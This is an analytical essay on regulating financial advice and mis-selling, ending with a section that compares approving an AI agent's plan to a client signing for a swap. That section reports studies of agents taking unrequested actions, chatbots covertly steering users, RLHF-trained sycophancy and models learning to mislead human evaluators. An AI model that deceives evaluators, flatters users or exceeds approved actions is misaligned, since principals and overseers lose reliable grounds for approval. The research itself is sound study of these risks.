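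Clients above that line have little protection. A registered dealer that recommends a swap must have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the client, but the CFTC's rules let the dealer rely on signed statements instead. The client confirms that it is exercising its own judgement and has procedures to ensure that its decision-makers can evaluate the swap. The dealer states that it is acting as the other party to the contract and is not assessing suitability. The directors might sign these statements on the same day as the loan papers. Banks that do little swap business need not register as dealers, so the duty may not apply to the company's own lender. The sale of the ten-year swap would probably go ahead under these rules.

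Towns get much more protection, partly because of what happened in places like Jefferson County. Under rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, a dealer that offers a swap to a state, city or county must have a reasonable basis for believing that the client has a qualified independent representative. The representative must know enough to evaluate the swap, undertake to act in the client's best interests, and judge whether the price is fair and the swap appropriate. Someone the dealer introduced to the client within the previous year does not normally count as independent. Another rule bars a dealer from making swaps with a local government for two years after the dealer or certain of its staff make more than a small political donation to one of that government's officials.

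A dealer that recommends a swap tailored to a town must also determine that the swap is in the town's best interests. It can avoid this duty if it gives no opinion on whether the town should sign, discloses that it is not acting in the town's best interests, and the town states in writing that it will rely on its own representative instead. Crestsign signed a similar non-reliance clause when nobody else was advising it on the swap, but a town can release the dealer only if its representative is qualified to advise it.

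The rule's weakness is that the representative may be a member of the town's own staff. This saves money and makes sense for a large city with an experienced treasurer, but the representative has to be independent only of the dealer, not of the town's politicians. If French cities had operated under this rule, the official who assessed a structured loan might have worked for the mayor who wanted its low opening payments. In Jefferson County, a better-qualified adviser might have questioned the price but would not necessarily have learned of the secret payments.

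### Suitability and appropriateness in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has applied since January 2018. Britain wrote the same tests into the FCA's rules and kept them after leaving the EU. The tests cover interest-rate swaps, and a small company normally counts as a retail client, so the property company gets protection that American securities rules would not give it.

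Before recommending a swap, the bank must assess whether it is suitable for the company. It has to learn about the directors' knowledge and experience, and the company's finances, ability to bear losses, aims and tolerance of risk. If it cannot get this information, it must not make a recommendation. It must also consider whether a cheaper or simpler product would meet the client's needs, and give a retail client a written report explaining why the recommendation fits.

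The ten-year swap should fail at this stage. The company wants to hedge five years of interest, which a five-year swap would do, and the longer contract adds a bet on interest rates that the directors did not ask for. If the bank recommended the ten-year swap anyway, the bank would have to explain in the written report how ten years of payments suited a five-year loan.

In a non-advised sale, the bank need only apply the appropriateness test, which covers the directors' knowledge and experience of such products. It does not have to check whether the company can afford the losses or whether the swap matches the loan. If the directors know too little or refuse to answer, the bank must warn them, but they can still buy the swap. The warning is in effect another disclosure and has the same weaknesses, although a blunt statement that the product is not appropriate for them may get more attention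 than 20 pages of risk factors.

Firms can sell some simple products, such as ordinary listed shares, without even this test if the client takes the initiative. A swap is too complex to qualify. The seller must also state the swap's costs in advance, including any margin built into the price. The garden centre's £58,000 should now appear in the bank's disclosure.

Banks therefore still have a reason to describe a sale as non-advised, but under EU law that description does not determine whether they gave advice. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered swaps that two Spanish banks had sold to companies without the required assessment. Applying the law that preceded MiFID II, it held that a bank gives investment advice if it recommends a swap to a particular client and either presents it as suitable for that client or bases the recommendation on the client's circumstances. By that test,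 Mr Gillard's emails to Crestsign would probably have counted as advice whatever the terms of business stated.

The duty on product design may also rule out the swap. A bank that creates a product must identify the clients whose needs it serves, and a bank that sells it must check that it reaches them. Done properly, this would limit a ten-year hedge to borrowers with a ten-year need. However, the bank defines the market itself and could do so more loosely, as "businesses concerned about rising rates".

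EU governments have been reluctant to go further. In May 2023 the European Commission proposed to ban commissions on sales made without advice. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a milder package, which allows commissions but sets stricter tests for them, and requires firms to check whether their products offer value for money. Much of the package is a directive, so national governments have to write it into their own law before it binds firms.

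### Britain's Consumer Duty

The FCA responded to the weakness of the non-advised sale with the Consumer Duty, which came into force on 31 July 2023. As Mondaq's *Consumer Duty Recalibrated* explains, the test is whether customers get good outcomes in practice, not only whether the firm met technical requirements. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their own financial aims. More detailed rules cover product design, price, customers' understanding and customer support.

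These duties do not depend on a recommendation, so the bank cannot avoid them by describing its meeting with the directors as information only. A bank that proposed a ten-year swap for a five-year loan would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, since the mismatch is visible in the contract at signing. Under the rule on price, the bank must also be able to show that the price is reasonable for what the customer gets. Where appropriate, firms must test whether customers understand their communications, much as the National Audit Office recommended in 2016.

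Under the Duty, the FCA does not expect firms to protect customers from every bad result, and directors who understood the risk and wanted the longer swap for a good reason could still buy it. The bank could instead offer the company a fixed-rate loan with the hedge built in, which the Duty would generally not cover because it generally does not apply to loans to companies.

On 29 June 2026 the FCA proposed to limit the Duty mainly to customers who live in the UK, and to make each firm in a chain of designers and sellers responsible only for its own conduct. The consultation closed on 18 September, and National Law Review's *UK Consumer Duty* (2026) reports that the FCA expects to publish final rules in the first quarter of 2027. Simon Walls, the FCA's executive director of markets, said the Duty was "never intended to become a Wholesale Duty", according to International Adviser's *Non-UK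 wholesale business removed from Consumer Duty scope*.

Lawyers for wholesale firms had hoped for more from the package, most of which Mondaq's *A Lot Of Changes, Not A Lot Of Change* describes as minor clarifications. A British property company dealing directly with its bank would notice little difference. The change to the rules on distribution chains could matter more where one bank designs a swap and another sells it, since each might assume that the other had checked whether the swap suited small borrowers.

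### Mortgages the borrower can repay

Congress went beyond suitability for home loans. Since January 2014, an American lender has had to make a reasonable, good-faith decision that the borrower can repay, based on eight factors, including income, employment, other debts and credit history. The lender must check the income and assets it relies on against documents such as tax forms or bank statements, which rules out the unverified applications that Washington Mutual accepted.

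The method for calculating the payment matters as much as the list of factors. A lender cannot use a low opening rate to judge whether a borrower can afford the loan. For the 2/28 loan of January 2005, it would have had to use the payment based on the market rate at the time plus the margin, about $1,600 a month instead of the opening $1,398. For a loan whose balance can grow, it must use the payment needed to pay off the largest balance the loan can reach. The family with the $400,000 payment-option loan would have had to show it could afford at least $3,357 a month, not $1,287. Most families who needed the low payment could not have shown this, so the lender would have had to turn them down.

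The basic test does not account for a rise in market rates, like the one that took the payment on that 2/28 to $1,945 after two years. A lender can get stronger legal protection by making a "qualified mortgage", but then it must usually judge whether the borrower can repay at the highest rate the contract allows in the first five years. Qualified mortgages cannot have growing balances or interest-only periods, and their fees are capped.

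Borrowers cannot waive this protection. A borrower whose lender ignored the test can sue for damages, generally within three years, and can use the breach to reduce the debt if the lender later tries to foreclose. A separate rule bars lenders from paying brokers more for a loan with a higher interest rate, which ended the commission that Woodward and Hall had studied.

A lender may find these rules crude because they can exclude a self-employed builder with a good business but poor records, who might have been a safe borrower. The test also covers only whether the borrower can repay, so a lender may still offer an affordable loan that is worse than one available elsewhere. The rules apply to consumer credit, so they would not protect the property company, whose directors are borrowing for business.

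### Who counts as a fiduciary?

A fiduciary must be loyal to the client throughout the relationship, and often has to avoid conflicts of interest rather than just manage them. American investment advisers owe this duty to their clients, as do professional advisers to municipalities under the Dodd-Frank Act. A client can agree to a specific conflict after a full explanation, but cannot waive the whole duty.

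Because the duty is so demanding, people fight over who owes it. In American retirement saving, the fight has concerned brokers and insurance agents who advise workers to move their pension savings when they change jobs or retire. The US Department of Labor decides who counts as a fiduciary under the 1974 law on workplace pensions, and since 1975 it has used a test with five parts. The adviser must:

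1. give advice on the value of investments or recommend buying or selling them;
2. do so regularly;
3. do so under a mutual understanding with the client;
4. expect the advice to be a primary basis for the client's decisions; and
5. fit the advice to the client's particular needs.

The regularity requirement excludes many people who give financial advice. Suppose an insurance agent meets a retiring worker once and recommends moving all $400,000 in her employer's plan into an annuity that pays him a commission. This may be the largest financial decision of her life, but he is not a fiduciary under the test because he advised her only once.

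A rule the Department of Labor issued in April 2024 would have covered such one-off advice. Insurers and agents sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect. The department's appeal ended in November 2025, and the courts issued final judgments against the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. The department's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal, restored the five-part test in the regulations from 20 April. The department has "no current plans" to write a replacement, according to its press release (Department of Labor, 2026). Later in the year it proposed changes to how pension plans choose their investments, which would not change the test for advisers, according to National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*.

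Daniel Aronowitz, the official in charge, argued that the 2024 rule imposed fiduciary duties where there was no relationship of trust and confidence, and that other regulators already supervise brokers and agents. The first point has some force, since most people know that a salesman earns money from sales. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about car dealers. The second point is weaker because the coverage is uneven. Regulation Best Interest applies when an agent recommends a mutual fund to a worker, but if the agent recommends a fixed annuity, which is normally an insurance contract and not a security, the worker depends on state insurance rules.

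Advisers who meet the test may not normally take pay that varies with their advice. An exemption from 2020, which survived the litigation, lets them do so if they give advice in the client's best interest, charge no more than a reasonable amount, avoid misleading statements and acknowledge in writing that they are fiduciaries. The client can later use that acknowledgement against them.

### Clients and sales outside the rules

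The strongest European protections apply to retail clients. MiFID II treats a company as professional if it meets two of three minimums: a balance sheet of €20 million, turnover of €40 million and own funds of €2 million. A bank may assume that professional clients have the knowledge and experience to understand the product, so the appropriateness test has almost no effect for them. The property company is too small to count as professional.

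Under EU rules, a smaller client can ask to be treated as a professional, but its signature alone is not enough. It must meet two of three conditions: frequent trading, an investment portfolio above €500,000, or at least a year's relevant work in finance. The firm must assess the client's expertise and warn it about the protections it will lose, and the client must confirm in a document separate from the contract that it understands the consequences. The directors of the property company have probably never traded a derivative, so they could not opt out of retail protections even if the bank urged them to. Towns, unlike large companies, start as retail clients under MiFID II and must also meet conditions before they can opt out.

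According to Travers Smith's *Consummate Professionals* (2026), a law-firm briefing, Britain's FCA published new rules on 20 November 2026 that allow clients to become professional through tests of wealth or expertise. The rules took effect on 1 December, though firms may use the old ones until 31 May 2028. The expertise test could improve on counting trades, since a retired derivatives lawyer may understand a swap without having traded recently. Wealth is a weaker sign of understanding, as the farmers in the British swap review showed. A better argument for the wealth route is that wealthy clients can afford advice and bear a loss, though some will not buy the advice.

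Non-advised sales remain the larger gap in most countries, partly because many people can't afford full advice and firms sell to them without it. In December 2026 the FCA finalised rules that let an adviser base a recommendation on only part of a client's circumstances. The advice must still be suitable, and the rules take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*. Rachel Vahey of the investment platform AJ Bell doubted that firms would find the service profitable, since they would still be liable if something went wrong. The narrower scope is also risky for clients, because an adviser who considered the property company's fear of rising rates but not the length of its loan could recommend the wrong swap in good faith.

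Even where a duty clearly applies, the client may be unable to enforce it in court. In Britain, a trading company generally cannot sue over a breach of the FCA's rules, and the Consumer Duty gives even individuals no right to sue. Regulation Best Interest created no new right for investors to sue, although customers can usually take a broker to arbitration. The EU court that ruled on the Spanish swaps left each country to decide what happens to a contract when the bank has skipped the assessment.

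Since April 2019, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has accepted complaints from businesses with a turnover below £6.5 million and either fewer than 50 employees or a balance sheet under £5 million. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking the regulator's rules into account, so the disclaimers that defeated the property company Crestsign in court would not necessarily defeat a complaint to the ombudsman. But the most it can order a firm to pay is less than £500,000, which would not cover Crestsign's break cost of about £600,000.

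## Have duties placed on the expert reduced the harm?

A duty can change what firms sell even if clients can rarely enforce it in court, because firms also fear regulators and bad publicity. Economists have measured such changes in American annuity and mortgage markets. South Korea is a harder case to explain, because its banks sold huge amounts of risky notes while the law was imposing such duties on them.

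### Annuities

A variable annuity is a contract in which a saver pays an insurer now in return for later income that depends on how the saver's chosen funds perform. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, so brokers gain when clients choose badly. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, estimated that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

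In 2016 the US Department of Labor put forward a forerunner of the 2024 rule that would have held these brokers to a fiduciary standard. Afterwards sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 per cent, and annuity sales overall became more sensitive to expenses. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so the fall is evidence only of how firms behaved when they expected a strict duty, and not of the effect of years under one. The fall also doesn't show what people who would have bought these annuities did instead. Some presumably bought a cheaper annuity, and others may have left the money in a bank account.

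Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, instead compared US states. State courts disagree about whether an ordinary broker is a fiduciary, so a broker selling the same kind of annuity can owe a strict duty in one state and a weaker one in a neighbouring state. A national trend is less likely to distort the estimated effect of the duty in this comparison than in a before-and-after one.

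Bhattacharya and colleagues then asked how a duty works. It might raise the average quality of advice just by raising the cost of being in business, since every firm would have to pay for lawyers, training and records whatever it sold, and some would close. It might also make bad advice in particular more expensive, because a firm that sells an unsuitable annuity risks a lawsuit. The remaining firms would then change what they recommend. The study found both effects in the data. If the duty had only raised compliance costs, each tightening of the rule would mainly have shrunk the industry.

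In the simulations, every further tightening of the duty improved the quality of advice. That result depends on the model of how firms enter the market and choose what to recommend. It also covers only the advice people receive, so the average leaves out savers whose brokers have closed and who now get no advice.

Regulation Best Interest and Britain's Consumer Duty are difficult to study in this way because each began on a single day for all or most of the firms it covered, leaving no similar firms outside it for comparison. British interest rates also rose sharply in the year before the Consumer Duty began in July 2023, so either the duty or higher rates could have caused a change in complaints or arrears since then.

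### Mortgages that lenders stopped making

The American ability-to-repay rule allowed a clearer test. For its first several years, a loan generally lost the stronger legal protection of a "qualified mortgage" if the borrower's total debt payments exceeded 43 per cent of income. Borrowers at 42 and 44 per cent are nearly alike, but lenders faced more legal risk with the borrower at 44, so any sudden change in lending at 43 per cent is probably due to the rule.

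DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, found that the rule had only a moderate effect on price but a much larger effect on the amount of lending. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or $500 to $750 a year on a loan of $500,000. The rule eliminated 15 per cent of the affected market and reduced borrowing for 20 per cent of the remaining borrowers.

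Those losses might be acceptable if the loans that disappeared were the ones most likely to fail. *How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit*, a summary from Rice Business, where Johnson teaches, concludes that they were not. According to the summary, the rule was based on the assumption of a strong link between the debt-to-income ratio and default, but the link was weak, and the rule cut access to credit without reducing defaults. This fits the evidence from Foote and colleagues that defaults in the crisis followed house prices more closely than monthly payments.

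The finding is narrow, though, because the 43 per cent limit applied mostly to mortgages too large for the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Loans they could buy were exempt at the time. The people the limit shut out were probably quite well off. DeFusco and colleagues also studied only that limit, so their results don't show whether the other parts of the rule that would have stopped the $400,000 payment-option loan were worth having.

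*Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020), a law-journal article, defends the rule partly by citing these other features, including the documents lenders must now gather and the record of earlier state laws against predatory lending. In a December 2020 rule, the CFPB dropped the 43 per cent limit, and it now looks mainly at how expensive the loan is. That seems a fair response to the evidence, since it replaced a badly set limit and kept the duty to check that borrowers can repay.

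### South Korea's index-linked notes

South Korea passed its Financial Consumer Protection Act after a 2019 scandal over derivative-linked funds. From 2021 the law required sellers to explain risks and to recommend only products that fitted the client. A firm that sold a product without explaining its risks properly could be fined up to half the value of the sales.

Around the time the law took effect, banks were selling large amounts of equity-linked securities tied to the H-index, which tracks big Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong. These notes paid a fixed return unless the index was below roughly 65 to 70 per cent of its starting level when they matured, in which case the buyer lost principal. A client who bought a 100 million won note with the index at 12,000 and a loss threshold of 65 per cent, or 7,800, would have got back about 46 million won if the index ended at 5,500 and she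 bore the whole fall. The index was above 12,000 in 2021 and had dropped into the 5,000s by the time many notes matured in 2024.

Banks and brokers sold 19.3 trillion won (about $14 billion) of the notes, including 8.2 trillion won sold by KB Kookmin Bank, according to Lokmat Times' *5 banks given prior notice of $1.37 billion in penalties* (2025). Investors lost 4.6 trillion won.

*3년 만에 내놓은 홍콩 ELS 제재 금액, 10분의 1 토막… 왜?*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, gives the most detailed account of what the inspectors found. Some banks did not show clients the simulations that applied the note's terms to past index movements and counted how often a buyer would have lost money. Another bank had a simulation that the issuer had run on 20 years of data, but included only 10 years of it in its explanatory document, which left out the 2008 crash.

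In an invented example, the 20-year record covers 200 possible starting months, and notes started in any of the 25 months before the crash would have ended in a loss. The client sees that one note in eight failed. Without the first ten years, she may see no losses at all, even though every remaining number is accurate. Danusso's complaint that the Italian court had not said which scenarios a bank should use looks well founded.

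Other documents contained little more than a statement that gains and losses depended on the underlying index, so an ordinary saver would not learn from them that she could lose half her money if the index fell sharply. Some banks also assessed a client's appetite for risk without considering what the client owned, and used the result to recommend the notes. A client's file could therefore contain a completed risk profile and an explanatory document even though nobody had asked whether she could afford the loss. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which makes the final decisions on penalties, treated these faults as breaches of the duty to explain and of the suitability principle.

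Sellers also had a duty to record their sales. The trade publication Structured Retail Products reports that the regulator fined Kookmin, Hana and Shinhan a total of 70 million won, less than $50,000, for breaching this duty when they sold the notes inside trusts. KB Securities, a broker, received a separate penalty of 1.68 billion won, partly for the same breach.

### How the fines shrank

The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects firms and proposes penalties, first calculated fines from the value of the sales, which put them close to investors' total losses. The amount then fell at every stage.

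| Stage | Fines on banks |
|---|---|
| First calculation | about 4 trillion won |
| Notice to five banks, November 2025 | about 2 trillion won |
| Proposal to the FSC, February 2026 | about 1.4 trillion won |
| Revised proposal, June 2026 | about 600 billion won |
| Final decision on seven banks, 4 November 2026 | 362 billion won |

In May 2026 the FSC sent the 1.4 trillion won proposal back and asked for more work on the facts and the law. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Returns Hong Kong ELS Sanction Proposal* (2026), officials worried about weakening the banks' capital, but also that too small a fine would send the wrong signal. They had also recently lost several court cases against financial firms. *FSS cuts Hong Kong ELS fines for five banks to 600b won* (Kim, 2026) reported that the June committee had lowered its rating of the banks' motive and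 method from "medium" to "low". Officials also had to decide how to treat sales made in the law's early months, when regulators were guiding firms rather than punishing them. The FSC did not explain the final reduction.

Kookmin's share of the fines was 172.3 billion won, about 2 per cent of the value of the notes it had sold. Brokers paid a further 9.3 billion won. The total was still the largest financial penalty the FSC had ever imposed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Banks, brokerages hit with record $277 million in fines*. The article quotes a banker who complained that the firms were paying twice for the same misconduct. Regulators had responded to earlier scandals mainly with partial suspensions of business and smaller administrative fines, according to 임 (2026) in *홍콩 ELS 사태 3년 만에 결론…불완전판매 제재 '새 기준'*.

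The banker had a point, because the firms had already paid customers about 1.4 trillion won, more than they had earned from selling the notes. The banks call the payments voluntary, although the regulator had told them to compensate part of the losses. Customers recovered roughly 30 per cent of their losses and bore the rest, about 3.2 trillion won. British swap customers whom the reviewers judged to have been mis-sold recovered a much larger share. Some Korean customers sued their banks for more, and the banks won some of those cases.

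How strongly the Korean case counts against duties on the expert depends on whether they were expected to prevent mis-selling or to help clients get compensation. The law did not stop the sales, but it was very new when many of them happened, and bank staff had not yet seen anyone pay a large fine under it. It did give regulators a legal basis for demanding money, and the threat of a fine in the trillions of won probably made the banks more willing to compensate people quickly.

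Compensation is a weaker deterrent than the total suggests. The banks lost money on these notes only because the index collapsed. If it had stayed above the threshold, hardly anyone would have complained, and the banks would have kept their profits despite leaving out the same simulations. The prospect of paying compensation gives a bank little reason to change its documents if it thinks a crash is unlikely. Inspections before losses occur would help more, and the FSS now says it wants to work that way.

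Sales may also move to products with lighter duties. The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Moves to Block a 'Second Hong Kong ELS'* reports that sales of variable insurance at three large banks rose from 94.4 billion won in 2023 to 985.9 billion in 2025. Sellers did not have to assess the customer's attitude to investment risk, though regulators were considering whether to require it. Rising demand for share-linked products could explain much of the increase, but a deputy head of the FSS said banks were selling similar risks in different forms. He promised that the next offender would get no reductions, which banks may doubt after the reductions of 2026.

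The FSC plans to introduce a guideline on explaining investment products in early 2027 and supports a bill that would require firms to act in the customer's best interest. Some bankers expect their employers to sue over the fines, and one told Korea JoongAng Daily that accepting them unchallenged might breach the managers' duty to the company. Another, quoted by 임, thought a lawsuit was unlikely because the fines were now much smaller.

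### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

A best-interest duty works by stopping the seller from putting his own gain first, so it does less if he honestly believes in the product. To test how common such belief is, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero looked at what Canadian financial advisers did with their own money. CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?* summarises a version of their paper that covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013.

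*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that advisers mostly invested their own money just as they told their clients to. They traded often, bought whatever had recently gone up, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. If conflicts of interest explained the bad advice, advisers would have sold expensive funds to clients and bought cheap ones for themselves. The advisers' net returns were minus 3 per cent a year, about the same as their clients'. CXO Advisory puts returns before fees, adjusted for market risk, at minus 0.68 per cent for advisers and plus 0.14 per cent for clients, which suggests that most of the clients' shortfall came from costs.

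Advisers in the study kept the same sort of portfolio after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests they had not held bad portfolios just so they could tell clients "I own this fund myself."

The industry may still be acting out of self-interest. In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero reported that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves, although differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisers earned from clients. Egan and colleagues found that brokers' interests strongly influenced annuity sales. Both findings can be true, because a firm that depends on commissions has good reason to hire people who already believe in expensive funds and to train others to believe in them. Each adviser can then be sincere even though the pay scheme shapes the advice.

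Neither disclosing a conflict of interest nor promising loyalty corrects an adviser's mistaken belief in a product. An adviser who holds such a belief could sincerely sign a statement that he was acting in the client's best interest. Asking what he owns himself would only reassure the client, because he would own the same product.

The duty of care is more useful here because it concerns the quality of the advice, not the adviser's motives. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to consider a product's cost, so one who sincerely recommends an expensive fund can still break the rule. Firms can also vet products centrally instead of leaving the judgement to salespeople, but this works only if someone at the firm or the regulator knows more than the salespeople do. Even a competent reviewer during the American housing boom would probably have shared the lenders' opinion of house prices.

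### Who loses the service

Complying with these duties costs money, and much of the cost is the same for small and large clients. If interviews, records and legal cover come to $500 a year for each client, that is 0.1 per cent for someone with $500,000 and 5 per cent for someone with $10,000. Firms therefore have a reason to drop smaller clients. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence that fiduciary duty raised fixed costs, which supports this worry.

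One reply is that many of these clients would lose little. The Canadian savers were paying for advice that left them worse off than a cheap index fund would have, so a small saver who lost such an adviser and bought the fund would gain. That is a good argument for people who would buy the fund, but others would leave their money in cash for 20 years or take tips from people who owe them no duty. The FSS already lists YouTubers and social-media influencers among its concerns about the Korean market. Whether a strict duty helps small savers overall depends on what they do without an adviser, which the average quality of the remaining advice does not show.

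A firm can also respond to a duty by producing proof of compliance that may have little to do with the client. The Korean risk profiles that ignored clients' assets seem to be an example. Both the firm's compliance staff and inspectors tend to end up checking the form rather than the judgement, because the form is easier to check.

The forms still have some value. Inspectors could catch the bank that cut a 20-year history to 10 years because the shortened history was in its own document. The penalties also suggest that regulators consider poor record-keeping less serious than failures in informing and advising clients. Kookmin's fine for breaching the duty to record sales was about 36 million won, against 172.3 billion won for failures in what it told and recommended to clients. Those fines give firms a reason to put their effort into the explanation. But penalties come years after the sale,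 and until then people see only a tidy file.

### Overriding adults' choices

Some people object to these rules on principle, because they think adults should be free to take risks with their own money that a regulator would not take. The rules vary considerably in how much they limit that freedom. A suitability duty or an appropriateness test usually still lets a determined client buy the product, but the ability-to-repay rule can stop a loan that both lender and borrower want.

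In many mis-selling cases the objection is weak because the client never chose to accept the risk. A Korean saver who was shown a record that left out 2008 did not agree to risk a repeat of 2008. Requiring the bank to show her the longer record, or to ask what she could afford to lose, gives her more control over the decision.

The objection that lending limits are paternalistic is much stronger when the borrower understood the loan. A trainee surgeon's debt payments might take 45 per cent of her income this year but perhaps only 20 per cent in four years. She knows more about her prospects than her payslips show, and buying the larger house now may be sensible. The 43 per cent limit left some borrowers like her with a smaller mortgage or none, which would be hard to justify as being for their own good.

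The better reply is that other people also pay when mortgages fail. Foreclosures can lower the price of nearby houses, and taxpayers may have to rescue the lenders. This is a reason to restrict her choice even if she is right about her own future, because the lender cannot easily tell her apart from borrowers who are wrong about theirs. But it holds only if the restricted group defaults more often, by enough to matter. The evidence suggests that this was not the case for the large mortgages just above the 43 per cent line.

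## Is approving an AI's plan like signing for a swap?

The trainee surgeon knew more about her prospects than her lender did. Someone who approves an AI system's plan is often in the opposite position, closer to that of a swap client. Suppose the manager of a small clinic, who has no technical training, asks an AI agent to move the patient records into a new program. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. The agent proposes to copy the records, check that the totals match and delete the old database, and the manager approves. The plan accurately describes what the agent will do, but the new program cannot store scanned letters, so deleting the old database destroys them.

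The comparison with swap sales rests on this argument:

1. An AI system proposes a plan to a principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, who cannot evaluate the plan directly.
2. The principal therefore approves on the strength of a description, which usually comes from the same system.
3. A description can be accurate and still leave out the fact that would have changed the principal's mind.
4. Something pulls the system towards winning approval whether or not the plan is good, as commission pulled the salesman.
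5. Therefore, the principal's approval is weak evidence that the plan serves the principal.

A manager's approval can be weak evidence that an AI's plan is good without being evidence that it is bad. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people approve good plans than bad ones. If the manager approves everything, her approval adds nothing to what was already known about the agent. An adviser with nothing to gain can still leave out an important fact by accident, so the argument would have some force even if the agent had no incentive like a commission. Such an incentive makes the problem worse, because the omissions will tend to be ones that help get the plan approved.

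### How people approve agents' requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention, which the company calls "approval fatigue". The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be reasonable.

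In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain words, including any money or data involved. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others.

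These people were therefore about 2.3 times as likely to approve a necessary action as an unrequested one. If 80% of an agent's requests are necessary, about 90% of those that such a person approves will be, so about one approved action in ten would still be unrequested. Another group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up for decision. All the groups reported feeling in control. But the participants risked nothing real, and some of the unrequested actions were helpful. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and without that request the 40% falls to 32%.

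Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. So did 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%) than those who did not (43%). Heavy users might hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which, if anything, probably understate carelessness.

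So the first premise is too narrow. Many principals could evaluate a request but don't, much as Miss L'Estrange could have read her order form. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

People can also supervise an AI without approving each step. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of Claude Code approve automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the work and stops it when it looks wrong may be supervising better than someone who clicks "yes" 200 times.

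### What an accurate description leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts typically show the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

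Like the stated payments on the garden centre's swap, the request is accurate but leaves out what matters. Nobody could find the swap's fair price by reading the contract, but the agent's script is on the user's own computer, where a technician or another program can read it. Designers can also show people the effects directly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a list of the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action, including destructive commands.

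A whole plan is harder to check than a command, because each step can look reasonable while the plan fails. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Some could edit the agent's plan or supervise its execution. Their involvement fixed some faulty plans but made the plans worse in other tasks, and it left people less confident and more mentally taxed. It also didn't help them judge when to trust the result, apparently because faulty plans looked plausible. Most adults can do these tasks themselves, so the clinic manager would probably have done no better with her database.

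### Does an AI system have anything like a commission?

A company can make an AI steer customers toward particular products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a free e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% of people picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2% did, and most of them did not notice the steering. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. People might take more care over a loan than a free e-book, but the result fits the earlier evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest rarely cures it.

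It is less clear whether a system without sponsors has a similar pull. Developers usually train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and agents, partly on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model to score well on those predictions. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the second model will score agreement highly, and further training can make the first model agree with users more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives this explanation of sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm what users already believe.

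Training a model on human approval can also make its errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers before and after such training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, which is worse than chance, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. The model won more approval without getting better at the tasks, and its wrong answers became more convincing. This is a case of reward hacking, in which training produces behaviour that scores well but is not what the developers wanted. It is the closest parallel to the swap sales because nobody had to intend the deception, and a sincere salesman can also learn from experience which phrases close a deal.

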